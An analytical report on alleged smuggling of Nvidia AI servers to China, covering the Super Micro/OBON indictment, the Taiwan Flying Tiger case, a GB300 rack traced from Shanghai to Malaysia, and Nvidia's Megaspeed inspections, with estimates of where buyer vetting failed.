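Super Micro knew the buyer's name, the size of every order, the delivery addresses and what the buyer claimed about its data centers. It also held the servers until they left Taiwan. OBON was a conspicuous customer, accounting for one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). According to the indictment, it was at one point the company's 11th most profitable customer.

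The same business made up a much smaller share of Nvidia's revenue, which was about $346 billion for the two fiscal years that roughly match 2024 and 2025. Even if Nvidia's chips had accounted for the entire price of OBON's servers, they would have brought in only about 0.7% of that revenue. Nvidia knew how many chips it had allocated to Super Micro and the serial numbers of the boards it had shipped, but its accounts didn't show where the finished servers went.

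Nvidia could see that Southeast Asia was buying many AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, ranks Thailand as the world's fifth-largest importer of AI chips, behind Singapore and Malaysia. Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, said he had never had a straight answer about how so many chips could be going to Southeast Asia without serving customers in China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* quotes him in its summary of an October 2026 Bloomberg report.

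High imports alone couldn't show smuggling, because a data center legally renting chips to Chinese customers and a warehouse forwarding servers to China would look the same in the regional totals. Telling the two apart requires information about individual buyers. Super Micro had that information for OBON from its own sales, and Nvidia could have asked for it. Nvidia could also have looked at trade records, since Bloomberg got OBON's imports from a commercial data service.

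Nvidia had another reason to recognize OBON's name. In its 2024 announcement, OBON said its servers would help launch Siam AI, which later became Thailand's first official Nvidia cloud partner. Siam AI's chief executive, who had previously run OBON, said Siam AI wasn't involved in the alleged smuggling. A person familiar with Siam AI told Bloomberg that OBON was one of Siam AI's server suppliers in Thailand. If so, OBON was reselling at least some hardware, and asking Siam AI where its servers came from might have revealed that.

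It is less certain how closely Nvidia examined such buyers. A New York Times investigation, republished by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, reports that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees are on its trade compliance team. Nvidia told Bloomberg that its diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers and that its partners had to commit to strict compliance "at every level".

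### The missing 100 megawatts

Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON didn't have the roughly 100 megawatts of data-center capacity needed to run the servers it ordered. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers in operation, so a new site of that size would have been newsworthy.

Public figures allow a rough check. The New York Times report values 74 servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the subject of a later case in Taiwan, at nearly $40 million, or about $540,000 each. Aolani (2026), a Singapore-founded cloud company, expects to have over 48,000 GPUs and more than 100 MW of capacity. That is about 2.1 kilowatts (kW) per GPU, including cooling and other equipment, or 17 kW for a server with eight GPUs.

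1. Servers: $2.5 billion ÷ $540,000 ≈ 4,600
2. Power: 4,600 × 17 kW ≈ 78 MW

The result is somewhat below the officials' figure, but it is based on the price of Blackwell servers, and the indictment also covers H100s and H200s. Servers with those older chips generally cost less, so the same money would have bought more of them, though each would also have used less power.

Epoch AI's figure of 141,000 H100-equivalents for this case gives another estimate of the power needed. If OBON's chips averaged 2.2 H100-equivalents each, as in Epoch's figures for Megaspeed, its servers would have held about 64,000 GPUs and needed around 130 MW. The officials' 100 MW is between the two estimates, so it seems reasonable for the whole $2.5 billion.

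Either estimate is large for Thailand. Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre* describes a planned site near Bangkok with 587 servers. OBON would have needed nearly eight such sites to house 4,600 servers. If Thailand's "few hundred" megawatts means 300, OBON's servers would have used a quarter to two-fifths of the country's AI data-center capacity.

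The mismatch would have been much less obvious at the start. At the Blackwell price, the nearly $100 million of revenue in the June 2024 quarter corresponds to about 185 servers needing 3 MW, which a startup could plausibly have found space for. The $510 million worth of servers allegedly diverted in the spring of 2025 would have needed another 16 MW within a few weeks. To catch the mismatch, someone had to keep a running total for each buyer and compare it with the buyer's verified capacity.

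Super Micro had the figures to do this. The alleged false leases suggest that its compliance team was asking about capacity, or at least that the defendants expected it to. A lease was weak evidence because the buyer supplied it. Super Micro could have called the landlord or the electricity company, or visited the building where the servers were supposed to be running. A cluster in use would also have led to repair requests. At the 5% annual failure rate that CNAS estimated for heavily used A100s, 37,000 GPUs would have had about 1,850 failures a year.

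Nvidia rejected the officials' argument. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country was "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". The company said startups can use servers to secure financing and infrastructure, including data-center space. On this view, it is normal for a young cloud company to have more servers than it can power.

That is a fair explanation for a temporary gap, but OBON bought servers for well over a year, and a lender would also want to know where the servers were going to run. Gregory Allen, a researcher who asked Nvidia about its compliance practices in the spring of 2025, told the Times that four Nvidia executives had said the company prevented smuggling partly by checking that customers had the power to run their chips. If Nvidia checked indirect customers such as OBON, it either missed the gap or accepted an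 explanation for it. If it checked only direct customers, it couldn't have caught OBON this way.

Nvidia's legal position is stronger. BIS first listed a data center's inability to confirm its power supply as a red flag in May 2025, around the time the $510 million in shipments ended. Before that, no rule required a seller to calculate a buyer's megawatts. Nvidia also sold to Super Micro rather than to OBON.

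### Super Micro's defense and reforms

Super Micro says individuals deceived it. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company said the alleged conduct violated its policies and compliance controls, and stressed that it wasn't a defendant. It ended Sun's contract and put Liaw and Chang on leave. Liaw also left the board, and the company later cut its remaining ties with both men. In May, chief executive Charles Liang told investors that no one at the company had been involved except those named in the indictment.

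The account of the compliance reviews supports part of this defense. Employees noticed the unusual growth and twice stopped shipments, and the defendants allegedly had to work around them. But the people accused of defeating the controls included a board member and the manager of a regional office, so the controls depended partly on people they were supposed to restrain. If BIS ever acts against Super Micro itself, it might also treat what those people knew as the company's own knowledge.

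Super Micro already had a poor record on financial controls. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* recounts that Nasdaq temporarily delisted the company in 2018 for failing to file financial statements, and that it paid a $17.5 million penalty in 2020 over accounting violations. Liaw resigned during that period, returned as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in late 2023. In 2024 Hindenburg Research, which was betting against the company's shares, accused it of new accounting irregularities and of violating export controls. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned soon afterward, saying it could no longer rely on management's financial representations. A special committee later found no evidence of fraud. None of this shows that Super Micro knew about a diversion, but it gave Nvidia and BIS reason to look beyond the company's assurances.

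In its first reforms after the indictment, Super Micro appointed DeAnna Luna as acting chief compliance officer, reporting to the general counsel. The general counsel began reviewing the global trade compliance program. Two independent directors opened a separate investigation with help from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала внутреннее расследование обстоятельств контрабанды подсанкционного ИИ-оборудования в Китай*.

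In August 2026 the company said an independent review had found that its current senior management, which no longer includes Liaw, didn't know about the alleged scheme. The company also announced several personnel actions, according to Fortune (2026). Giving compliance a reporting line to the general counsel could make it harder for sales executives to get a hold on a shipment lifted. Also requiring evidence from outside the sales department before anyone could release a shipment would help more.

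### The other US prosecutions

Prosecutors have brought several smaller cases, most involving simpler deceptions. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) describes a case centered on ALX Solutions of California. Its two founders allegedly set it up shortly after BIS began requiring licenses and used it to export GPUs to China without a license.

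In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through other countries, using a Tampa company called Janford Realtor that did no real-estate business. The next month, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation into at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had already pleaded guilty. In October 2026, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui over servers containing $300 million worth of AI chips, according to Engadget.

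Another case became public within two weeks of the Super Micro indictment. Prosecutors accused two Americans and a Hong Kong national of conspiring to send servers to China through a Thai company. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said it had supplied no GPUs to the would-be buyers, who had failed its diligence process. Fortune (2026) identified the three as English, Kelly and Zheng, and reported in May that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

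| Case | Company allegedly deceived | Check that allegedly failed |
|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Its chip suppliers | Vetting of a newly formed buyer |
| Florida, November 2025 | Suppliers to a front company | Vetting of the buyer's business and the chips' destination |
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | Sellers of H100s and H200s | Buyers' statements about who the chips were for |
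| Super Micro, March 2026 | Super Micro | End-user documents, compliance reviews and a site audit |
| English, Kelly and Zheng, March 2026 | None, by Nvidia's account of its own sales | None at Nvidia, which says it turned the buyers away |
| Greg Lui, October 2026 | Suppliers of the servers | The declared destination |

The entries for ALX Solutions and Lui are inferences from the charges, since a supplier could also have known where the hardware was going. In most of these cases, the check that failed was one a seller makes before shipping, using information from the buyer. Super Micro also sent auditors after delivery, but prosecutors say people working for the company helped the buyer prepare for them.

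Nvidia's success in the second Thai case shows that vetting can stop a buyer who approaches the chip designer directly. OBON instead bought from an integrator that already had an allocation of chips. Prosecutors say a senior executive there wanted the sales to go through.

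## May to August 2026: joint customer approval and the Taiwan case

A Taiwanese case that became public in May 2026 involves Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation chip. Buyers needed approval from both Nvidia and Super Micro. Flying Tiger, a Taiwanese server trader, got that approval in 2025 for 130 servers, which it said it would run in Taiwan. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung say that 74 of them went to China, and they have charged employees of both companies.

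### What a buyer had to get through

The procedure had four parts, according to an account of the indictment in UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, from a Taiwanese news site:

1. Nvidia vetted the buyer and put it on an approved list, often called the white list.
2. The buyer signed statements about the end user and the end use, and both companies reviewed them.
3. The buyer promised not to resell the servers.
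4. For an order of eight or more servers, sales and technical staff from both companies inspected the site where the servers would run.

Each company's Taiwan office and headquarters then had to agree to the sale, making four approvals in all. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives the threshold for an inspection as more than eight servers, and 130 servers was far above that.

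Nvidia learned much more this way than it normally does from a sale to an integrator. It knew who was supposed to operate the servers, and in which building, before any of them left Super Micro. But this information came from the buyer, and it described a plan rather than where the servers actually were.

### From approval to export

Prosecutors date the scheme to February 2025, when Flying Tiger's owner and general manager allegedly arranged for a company in Japan to serve as a transit point. The two men then got Flying Tiger onto Nvidia's list through "unidentified means", according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. From July, a senior sales manager at Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary allegedly told them how the review worked so they could prepare the right papers. He also allegedly contacted a senior partner manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office,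 who applied for an allocation of servers.

Flying Tiger bought through Albatron Technology, a Super Micro distributor, which advanced the money, so Super Micro didn't examine where Flying Tiger's funds came from. Prosecutors say the payment originated with a Chinese company and that the Nvidia manager hid this.

On September 8, 2025, Flying Tiger's general manager signed a statement naming it as the end user and Taiwan as the place of installation. Two days later, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro visited the site, a data center run by Taiwan's Chief Telecom. Super Micro then agreed to sell the 130 servers in batches of two, 64 and 64. Flying Tiger's original customer couldn't pay, so Albatron's general manager allegedly introduced a Chinese one, and a second followed.

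| Left Taiwan | Servers | Route | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2026 | 16 | Direct to China | First Chinese customer |
| January 30 | 26 | Through Indonesia | Second Chinese customer |
| February | 24 | Through Indonesia | First Chinese customer |
| Before April 11 | 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong | Second Chinese customer |
| Never | 56 | Stopped before export to Japan | None |

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told members of Congress in May 2025 that such systems were too large to move easily between countries. One defendant in Taiwan asked for a driver with a forklift to move the systems, according to a text message in the indictment that The Business Times quotes.

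The scheme was discovered after customs officers noticed irregularities in the last batch of servers and asked for a Taiwanese permit for exporting strategic high-tech goods. The trader handling the shipment allegedly applied with a document pasted together from pages of Super Micro's website. A Coast Guard unit was also investigating him for smuggling. Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* reported that investigators searched 12 locations and seized 50 servers on May 20, 2026, and that a court soon ordered the detention of three men. Later counts put the number of intercepted servers at 56.

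The delivery schedule had offered an earlier chance to catch the scheme. The first 66 servers had left Taiwan by the end of February, and the third batch, the last 64, arrived in March, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*. If someone honest had checked Chief Telecom before releasing the third batch, they would have found none of the earlier servers there. Requiring a count of each delivery before releasing the next would have briefly delayed Flying Tiger's order and might have prevented the company from getting the last 64 servers.

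One reported motive suggests that the approved list can encourage diversion. UDN's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴* reports that when its first customer's funding fell through, Flying Tiger feared losing its place on the list if it didn't complete the order. This can't explain the whole scheme, since prosecutors say Flying Tiger meant to resell from the start. But a buyer that risks its approval by canceling has a reason to find another customer quickly and ask few questions. Nvidia could reduce that pressure by letting buyers cancel without penalty.

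### The people charged

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery. Some reports put the number at nine because they include a defendant in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from Albatron. Flying Tiger's owner has fled, and the authorities are looking for him.

| Company | Person charged | Alleged role | Sentence sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Taiwan office | Senior partner manager | Obtained the allocation and hid the buyer's lack of space and money | 5 years |
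| Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary | Senior sales manager | Coached the buyer through the review | 5 years |
| Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary | Another senior sales manager | Learned where the servers were going and took a share of the profits | 5 years |
| Albatron, the distributor | General manager | Arranged the purchase and the advance payment | Leniency, after a confession |
| Chief Telecom, the data-center company | Project manager | Made it look as if the buyer had rented enough working space | 3 years |
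| Flying Tiger, the buyer | General manager | Signed the false end-user statement | 3 years |
| Long Wins, a trading company | Owner | Brought in a Chinese customer | 5 years |
| An export business | Trader | Filed the export papers | 18 months |

The case is still at an early stage, with preparatory hearings held on October 16 and November 16. At the second, Chief Telecom's project manager denied guilt. He compared his company to a landlord and said customers in the industry often move their servers, according to UDN. He also said Flying Tiger had told him it would sell the servers to Japan, and that he did not suspect they were going to China until after the Lunar New Year.

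Even by his account, somebody at the data center knew that the buyer didn't plan to keep the servers there. Nvidia and Super Micro needed that information, and they might have gotten it by asking Chief Telecom's management directly. If the charges against the project manager are true, asking only him might not have worked.

### Four approvals and one site visit

A second approval helps most when the second company can catch what the first one missed. Here, both companies relied on the September 10 visit. The Nvidia manager, one of the Super Micro managers and Albatron's general manager attended, along with the owners of Flying Tiger and Long Wins. They allegedly let colleagues unaware of the scheme believe that the site was suitable. The Nvidia manager then told his superiors that the inspection was complete and asked them to approve the order. UDN reports that he did so before the review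 had finished.

A second approval adds much less protection when both companies rely on the same evidence. Suppose, using invented rates, that each company alone would approve a dishonest buyer 20% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve the buyer only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If three-quarters of each company's mistakes instead came from the same misleading site report, both would approve the buyer about 15% of the time. Similarly, the two headquarters could add little protection if they had only what their Taiwan offices sent them.

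Both companies also gave part of the checking to people who had reason to want the sale. Super Micro's two managers received bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000 for completing the order, according to Lianhe Zaobao. These were sales bonuses, so their normal pay already rewarded approval before anyone offered a share of the resale profits. An honest salesperson has a weaker form of the same incentive, because turning away a large customer means a smaller bonus and perhaps a missed target.

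Flying Tiger's resale profits were much larger. Prosecutors put them at $21.2 million after the cost of the servers, or about $287,000 for each of the 74. At that rate, the full order would have earned the company $37 million, and it could have offered a large share to anyone whose approval it needed.

Local sales staff are useful because they know the customers, speak the language and can often recognize a shell company faster than a lawyer in California. Technical staff also joined the inspections. But salespeople can share this knowledge without deciding whether the buyer passes. It would be safer for compliance staff or an outside firm to choose the inspection date, collect the documents from the landlord and report directly to headquarters. The two companies could also divide the work, with one inspecting the site and the other tracing the money, so that a single false report couldn't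 satisfy both.

### The power the site lacked

Flying Tiger showed the visitors a price quotation from Chief Telecom instead of a lease. A quotation doesn't reserve space or electricity. The site was a working data center but didn't have the racks, power or bandwidth for 130 of the servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relays a DIGITIMES report.

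The order's power needs can be estimated from the same figure as OBON's, about 17 kW per server:

- First batch: 2 × 17 kW = 34 kW
- First two batches: 66 × 17 kW ≈ 1.1 MW
- Whole order: 130 × 17 kW ≈ 2.2 MW

Many commercial data centers could easily power the first batch. But the whole order would have taken up roughly 200 racks in a hall wired for 10 kW per rack, which is plenty for most business servers. The reports of the indictment don't give the capacity of the area Flying Tiger claimed to be renting, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

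A visitor can't see 2.2 MW of power capacity by walking through a hall full of other customers' machines, but can easily count the racks set aside. A data-center lease also normally states how much power the tenant has reserved. This case involved one buyer, one order and one named building, whereas with OBON somebody would have had to keep a running total.

BIS's red flag about data-center power and space was also in force by the time of the visit. Huang had repeatedly said that Nvidia gave priority to customers who could use its products immediately. Nvidia's argument about startups doesn't fit Flying Tiger well, because Flying Tiger had declared that it already had the space. If the staff on the visit accepted a quotation as proof, they either missed an obvious defect or had no clear instruction to insist on a lease.

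### The companies as victims

Taiwan was planning to align its rules with US chip controls, but in the meantime prosecutors had to use other local laws, including breach of trust. That offense applies to people who manage another party's affairs and harm that party by betraying their duty, so the indictment treats Nvidia and Super Micro as wronged parties. Prosecutors say the defendants damaged the companies' reputations and share prices. They also say officials began inspecting every export of the products concerned, which delayed deliveries and left the companies owing penalties to customers.

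Neither company is accused of anything in Taiwan, and a conviction wouldn't settle whether their controls were good enough. Taipei Times quotes prosecutors as saying that both companies had "rigorous internal control procedures". Prosecutors have a reason to describe the controls as strict, since a breach of trust is easier to prove if the employee's duty was clear. Their description mainly helps to show what the defendants allegedly violated, and is little evidence of how well the procedures worked.

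US law could treat the same facts differently, because BIS may attribute employees' knowledge to their company. If the court in Keelung finds that managers at Nvidia and Super Micro knew the servers wouldn't stay in Taiwan, the companies would be victims in the Taiwan case, but BIS might question them about their own knowledge. It is uncertain whether BIS would pursue them, because the managers allegedly deceived their superiors too.

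Nvidia does not consider itself a victim in the case. Its representatives told Taiwanese officials that they disagreed with the charges against its manager, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, a republished Bloomberg report. Nvidia said it had investigated thoroughly and found no sign that he knew of the alleged diversion. If that is right, it would clear the employee but reflect worse on the procedure, because Nvidia would have approved 130 servers for a site that couldn't run them even though no one at the company deliberately got around the rules.

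### Who should have stopped it

Huang arrived in Taipei on May 23, two days after the first detentions, and reporters asked him about the case. He said Nvidia was "rigorous" in explaining the rules to its partners, but "Ultimately Super Micro has to run their own company." He said he hoped Super Micro would improve its compliance. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia CEO Urges Super Micro To Tighten Up On Compliance* also reports Super Micro's reply that its due diligence was "in alignment with Nvidia and other partners" and its call for industry-wide solutions.

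At that point the authorities hadn't detained anyone from either company. The indictment makes Huang's division of labor harder to defend, because Nvidia had put Flying Tiger on its own list, sent its own staff to the site and approved the order. Super Micro replied that its checks included verification after shipment, yet 74 servers had left Taiwan by then. Under joint approval, each company could point to the other's part in the decision.

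In June, investigators searched Super Micro's Taiwan office along with Albatron and Chief Telecom. Super Micro put four employees on leave and said it was working with the authorities. It later attributed the arrests of two former employees to that cooperation, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Customs and the Coast Guard had already uncovered the shipments, though the company may well have helped investigators identify people on its staff. Super Micro also said industry and governments needed to work together on supply-chain visibility, according to Hindustan Times' *Taiwan Steps Up Probe Into AI Hardware Smuggling*.

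### Nvidia shortens its list

Nvidia was tightening its own checks by then. On July 13, 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the company had removed more than half of its authorized customers in Asia. Nair relayed the story for Reuters in *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify it. Nvidia had stepped up its reviews in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan over several months. Most of the customers it had previously approved, neoclouds in particular, failed the first review, though they could make changes and reapply.

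Nvidia's staff now visited customers' data centers, verified their contracts and interviewed end users. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that one aim was to weed out shell companies. The US Commerce Department provided oversight and political backing.

The figure of more than half counts customers, not chips, so a few large buyers could have stayed on the list and kept most of the trade. Failing a review isn't evidence of smuggling, since a young cloud company might have lacked only a signed lease. But if most approved buyers couldn't pass a closer review, the earlier approvals, including the one Flying Tiger received, can't have meant much.

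The Taiwan case's role in the change is less clear. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) linked the tougher checks to the investigations of Super Micro, while the Financial Times emphasized pressure from Washington. *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (TNW, 2026) described the shorter list as Nvidia's response to the Taiwan scheme. But the cut to the list became public six weeks before the indictment, and the reviews had been under way for months in three other countries. The arrests probably added to existing pressure.

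The new checks would have given Nvidia a better chance of stopping Flying Tiger. Verifying the contract should have exposed the quotation, as long as the reviewer contacted someone at Chief Telecom other than the project manager. The site visit and the interview would have been weaker tests, because Nvidia had already visited the site and Flying Tiger had already claimed to be the end user. Much would still have depended on who did the checking, because Nvidia's small trade compliance team would have found it hard to inspect data centers across Asia without help from the company's sales offices.

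## November 2026: a server rack traced from Shanghai, and the Megaspeed inspections

Nvidia's stricter reviews in 2026 applied to customers still seeking to buy and could not recover hardware that had already been diverted. In November, some of that hardware appeared in the paperwork for a Chinese bank loan. Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank, offering as collateral a GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs and can weigh more than 1,500 kg. Shipping one to China requires a US license.

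Bloomberg found the rack's serial number in the lender's filings and reported on November 27 that the rack was at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data center in Shanghai. The Straits Times republished the report as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

### From a loan filing to Malaysia

The trace took three steps:

1. Bloomberg typed the serial number into a public warranty database. The database identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte and gave a model name that matched the company's GB300 NVL72.
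2. Bloomberg sent Gigabyte the number and asked who had bought the rack and when. Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy.
3. On November 30, as its shares fell, Gigabyte held a press conference. Its spokesman, Vincent Liu, said the serial numbers matched shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. He didn't name the customer, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, a Reuters report.

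The filing gave a number for the whole rack rather than for one GPU board, so Gigabyte could go straight to its own sales records without asking Nvidia. Those records answered only one of the open questions:

| Question | Answer by early December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the rack? | Gigabyte | Warranty database, confirmed by Gigabyte |
| Who received it first? | An unnamed Malaysian company | Gigabyte's shipping records |
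| Who sent it to China, when and by what route? | Unknown | None |
| Who had it in November 2026? | Shanghai Shuoyao | The loan filings |
| Were the original 72 GPUs still inside? | Unknown | None |

Gigabyte said the equipment should not have ended up in Shanghai and that it didn't know how the equipment got there. The Malaysian customer may have sent the rack to China or sold it to someone who did.

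The evidence that the rack is in Shanghai comes from loan paperwork. A borrower could pledge a machine it doesn't have, and smugglers have copied server labels before. But a bank has good reason to inspect a rack before lending against it, and Gigabyte didn't dispute the finding. The $14 million loan is a little odd for one rack. Indosat paid about $3 million per rack for the previous generation, so the same money would have bought four or five. Shuoyao may have pledged other equipment too, or the bank may have valued the rack at far more than its price outside China.

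### What the customer had promised

Gigabyte said it had obtained the required export permits and written promises against diversion, which is most of what a seller can do through paperwork. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that these promises barred resale to restricted destinations, while Newsbricks (2026), a less established source, describes a contract that prohibited all resale. Under the narrower version, the customer could have sold the rack to another Malaysian company without breaking its promise. Gigabyte also said it told customers not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities.

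Gigabyte asked the customer for an explanation and said it would stop shipments if it confirmed a breach. The threat was mild, because Gigabyte believed it had sent the customer only small quantities since the rack. It described the rack, which cost roughly $3 million, as a sample unit. Customers normally test a sample before placing a larger order, so Gigabyte had a reason to ask how the tests were going and to see the rack running. Nobody has established when the rack left Malaysia, so some of the later shipments may have gone to a customer that no longer had it.

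Liu said the customer wasn't among the companies Washington had blacklisted the week before, according to Newsbricks. He also said that neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted Gigabyte. Gigabyte promised deeper checks on buyers' origins and shareholders. These checks could expose a front company but would be less effective against an established firm that decides to resell.

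### Why the trace came a year late

A serial-number trace can't begin until somebody finds the hardware. When the rack left Malaysia, nothing changed in Gigabyte's files, and the invoice still showed a permitted customer in a permitted country. About a year passed between the shipment and the discovery. Even then, the trace depended on a company needing a loan, a lender recording the serial number and a journalist reading the filing, and an owner with enough cash would have left no such record.

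Other hardware at the same site shows how easily a trace can fail. Shanghai Kezhan, a second company there, described a GB200 server when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. It also disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips. Their model names began with a Gigabyte prefix, but the documents gave no serial numbers, so Gigabyte couldn't look them up. A third company, Shanghai Longjie, pledged servers from Super Micro and Dell with chips from Nvidia's older Hopper generation. Bloomberg couldn't tell whether the United States had approved those shipments.

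Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to the businesswoman Alice Huang had used up to $270 million worth of AI computing equipment to raise money. The records list much of the equipment at the same data center. The rack that Gigabyte traced would account for roughly 1% of that value.

Customs data can give an earlier warning because someone must file it when the goods move. In May 2025 Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers. Each unit was priced at $264,108, too high for a chassis but about right for a server with Hopper chips. At that price the shipment held around 42 units. Software that compared descriptions, codes and prices could have flagged it within days, though it couldn't have identified the original buyers without serial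 numbers.

### What Nvidia could have added

Nvidia didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions about the rack. Its sales records would probably have led only to Gigabyte, which was already known from the warranty database. Nvidia could have helped more with identifying the rack's contents. Its device records and Gigabyte's build record should together yield the identifiers of the 72 GPUs, which an inspector could use to check whether anyone had swapped or sold any of them. If the Malaysian customer had enrolled the rack in Fleet Intelligence, which was voluntary then, the "last seen" time might also have narrowed down when the rack left.

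Nvidia's records matter more when the only clue is a GPU identifier read from a running machine. In October 2026 the security firm Lava reported finding 32 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) explains that the software gave each GPU's model name and unique identifier, and that the internet addresses appeared to be in China. Nobody can look up such an identifier in a warranty database for server cases, and Nvidia is the company most likely to be able to match it to a sale.

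Lava cautioned that its evidence didn't establish an export violation, since a proxy could make a machine elsewhere appear to be in China. Nvidia didn't deny the findings, but replied that the diversion in recent court cases came to "less than one half of one percent" and that smuggling was "a nonfactor". Court cases cover only detected diversion. Epoch AI calculated that the diverted or missing chips in indictments and press investigations alone had about a quarter as much computing power as the chips China had acquired legally or made itself.

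### Megaspeed's purchases

The Shanghai data center has several links to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company behind the second-largest entry in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. In 2024 the company used an image of the Yangtze River Delta Project to describe its largest data center to investors, without saying which country it was in. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and that their relationship is "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted Nvidia hardware to the site. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

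Megaspeed's purchases are better documented. Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation, according to Bloomberg, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* puts Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia equipment at about $4.6 billion, a figure from Bloomberg's review of trade records. Megaspeed rented much of the equipment to Alibaba.

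At least some of it came through integrators. Aivres, the California company that supplied Indosat, was one of them, according to a New York Times analysis of trade records. Reuters reviewed shipping records that list Gigabyte's server subsidiary, Giga Computing, among the suppliers of Megaspeed's Indonesian unit. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

### Nvidia's inspections

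Even so, Nvidia sent its own staff to look for the hardware, so the case tests what a chip designer can learn by visiting. The US Commerce Department had opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) takes these dates from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments.

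In May 2025, Jensen Huang, who isn't related to Alice Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and called Nvidia's two-ton Grace Blackwell systems "fairly easy to keep track of", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'There's no evidence of any AI chip* (2025).

Huang gave his fullest account of the inspections to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. Nvidia teams had visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia, he said, and reported no evidence to support the diversion claims. Some equipment was still in boxes, awaiting installation. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* adds that Huang learned of the decision later and couldn't recall when.

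Two days earlier he had told House members he didn't know why Nvidia had put Megaspeed on the list, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026). He may have asked his staff between the two hearings. The refusal is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Nvidia stopped selling only a month after investigators asked for its records.

The thoroughness of the inspections is in dispute. In the hearing record (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying "when he said he counted every one of Megaspeed's chips" and cited reports that the chips were turning up in Shanghai. Huang maintains that he has always told the truth. In his written testimony he said he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", but he also promised to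 "get to the bottom" of the recent reports. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia wants to 'get to the bottom'* contrasts this promise with his earlier position.

Nvidia's catalog of Megaspeed's hardware listed about 50,000 fewer GPUs than Bloomberg's import total, a gap of 37%. The unlisted chips could have been in unopened boxes, at sites nobody visited, or with lawful later buyers. The trade data could also be wrong.

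The integrators' sales files contained much of the list that Nvidia needed for a full check. If Nvidia had combined those files and picked ten GPUs at random, and 37% had been missing, it would have had a 99% chance of picking at least one missing GPU. A chip in a closed box would then have counted as one that Megaspeed hadn't shown, and Megaspeed would have had to open the box or explain.

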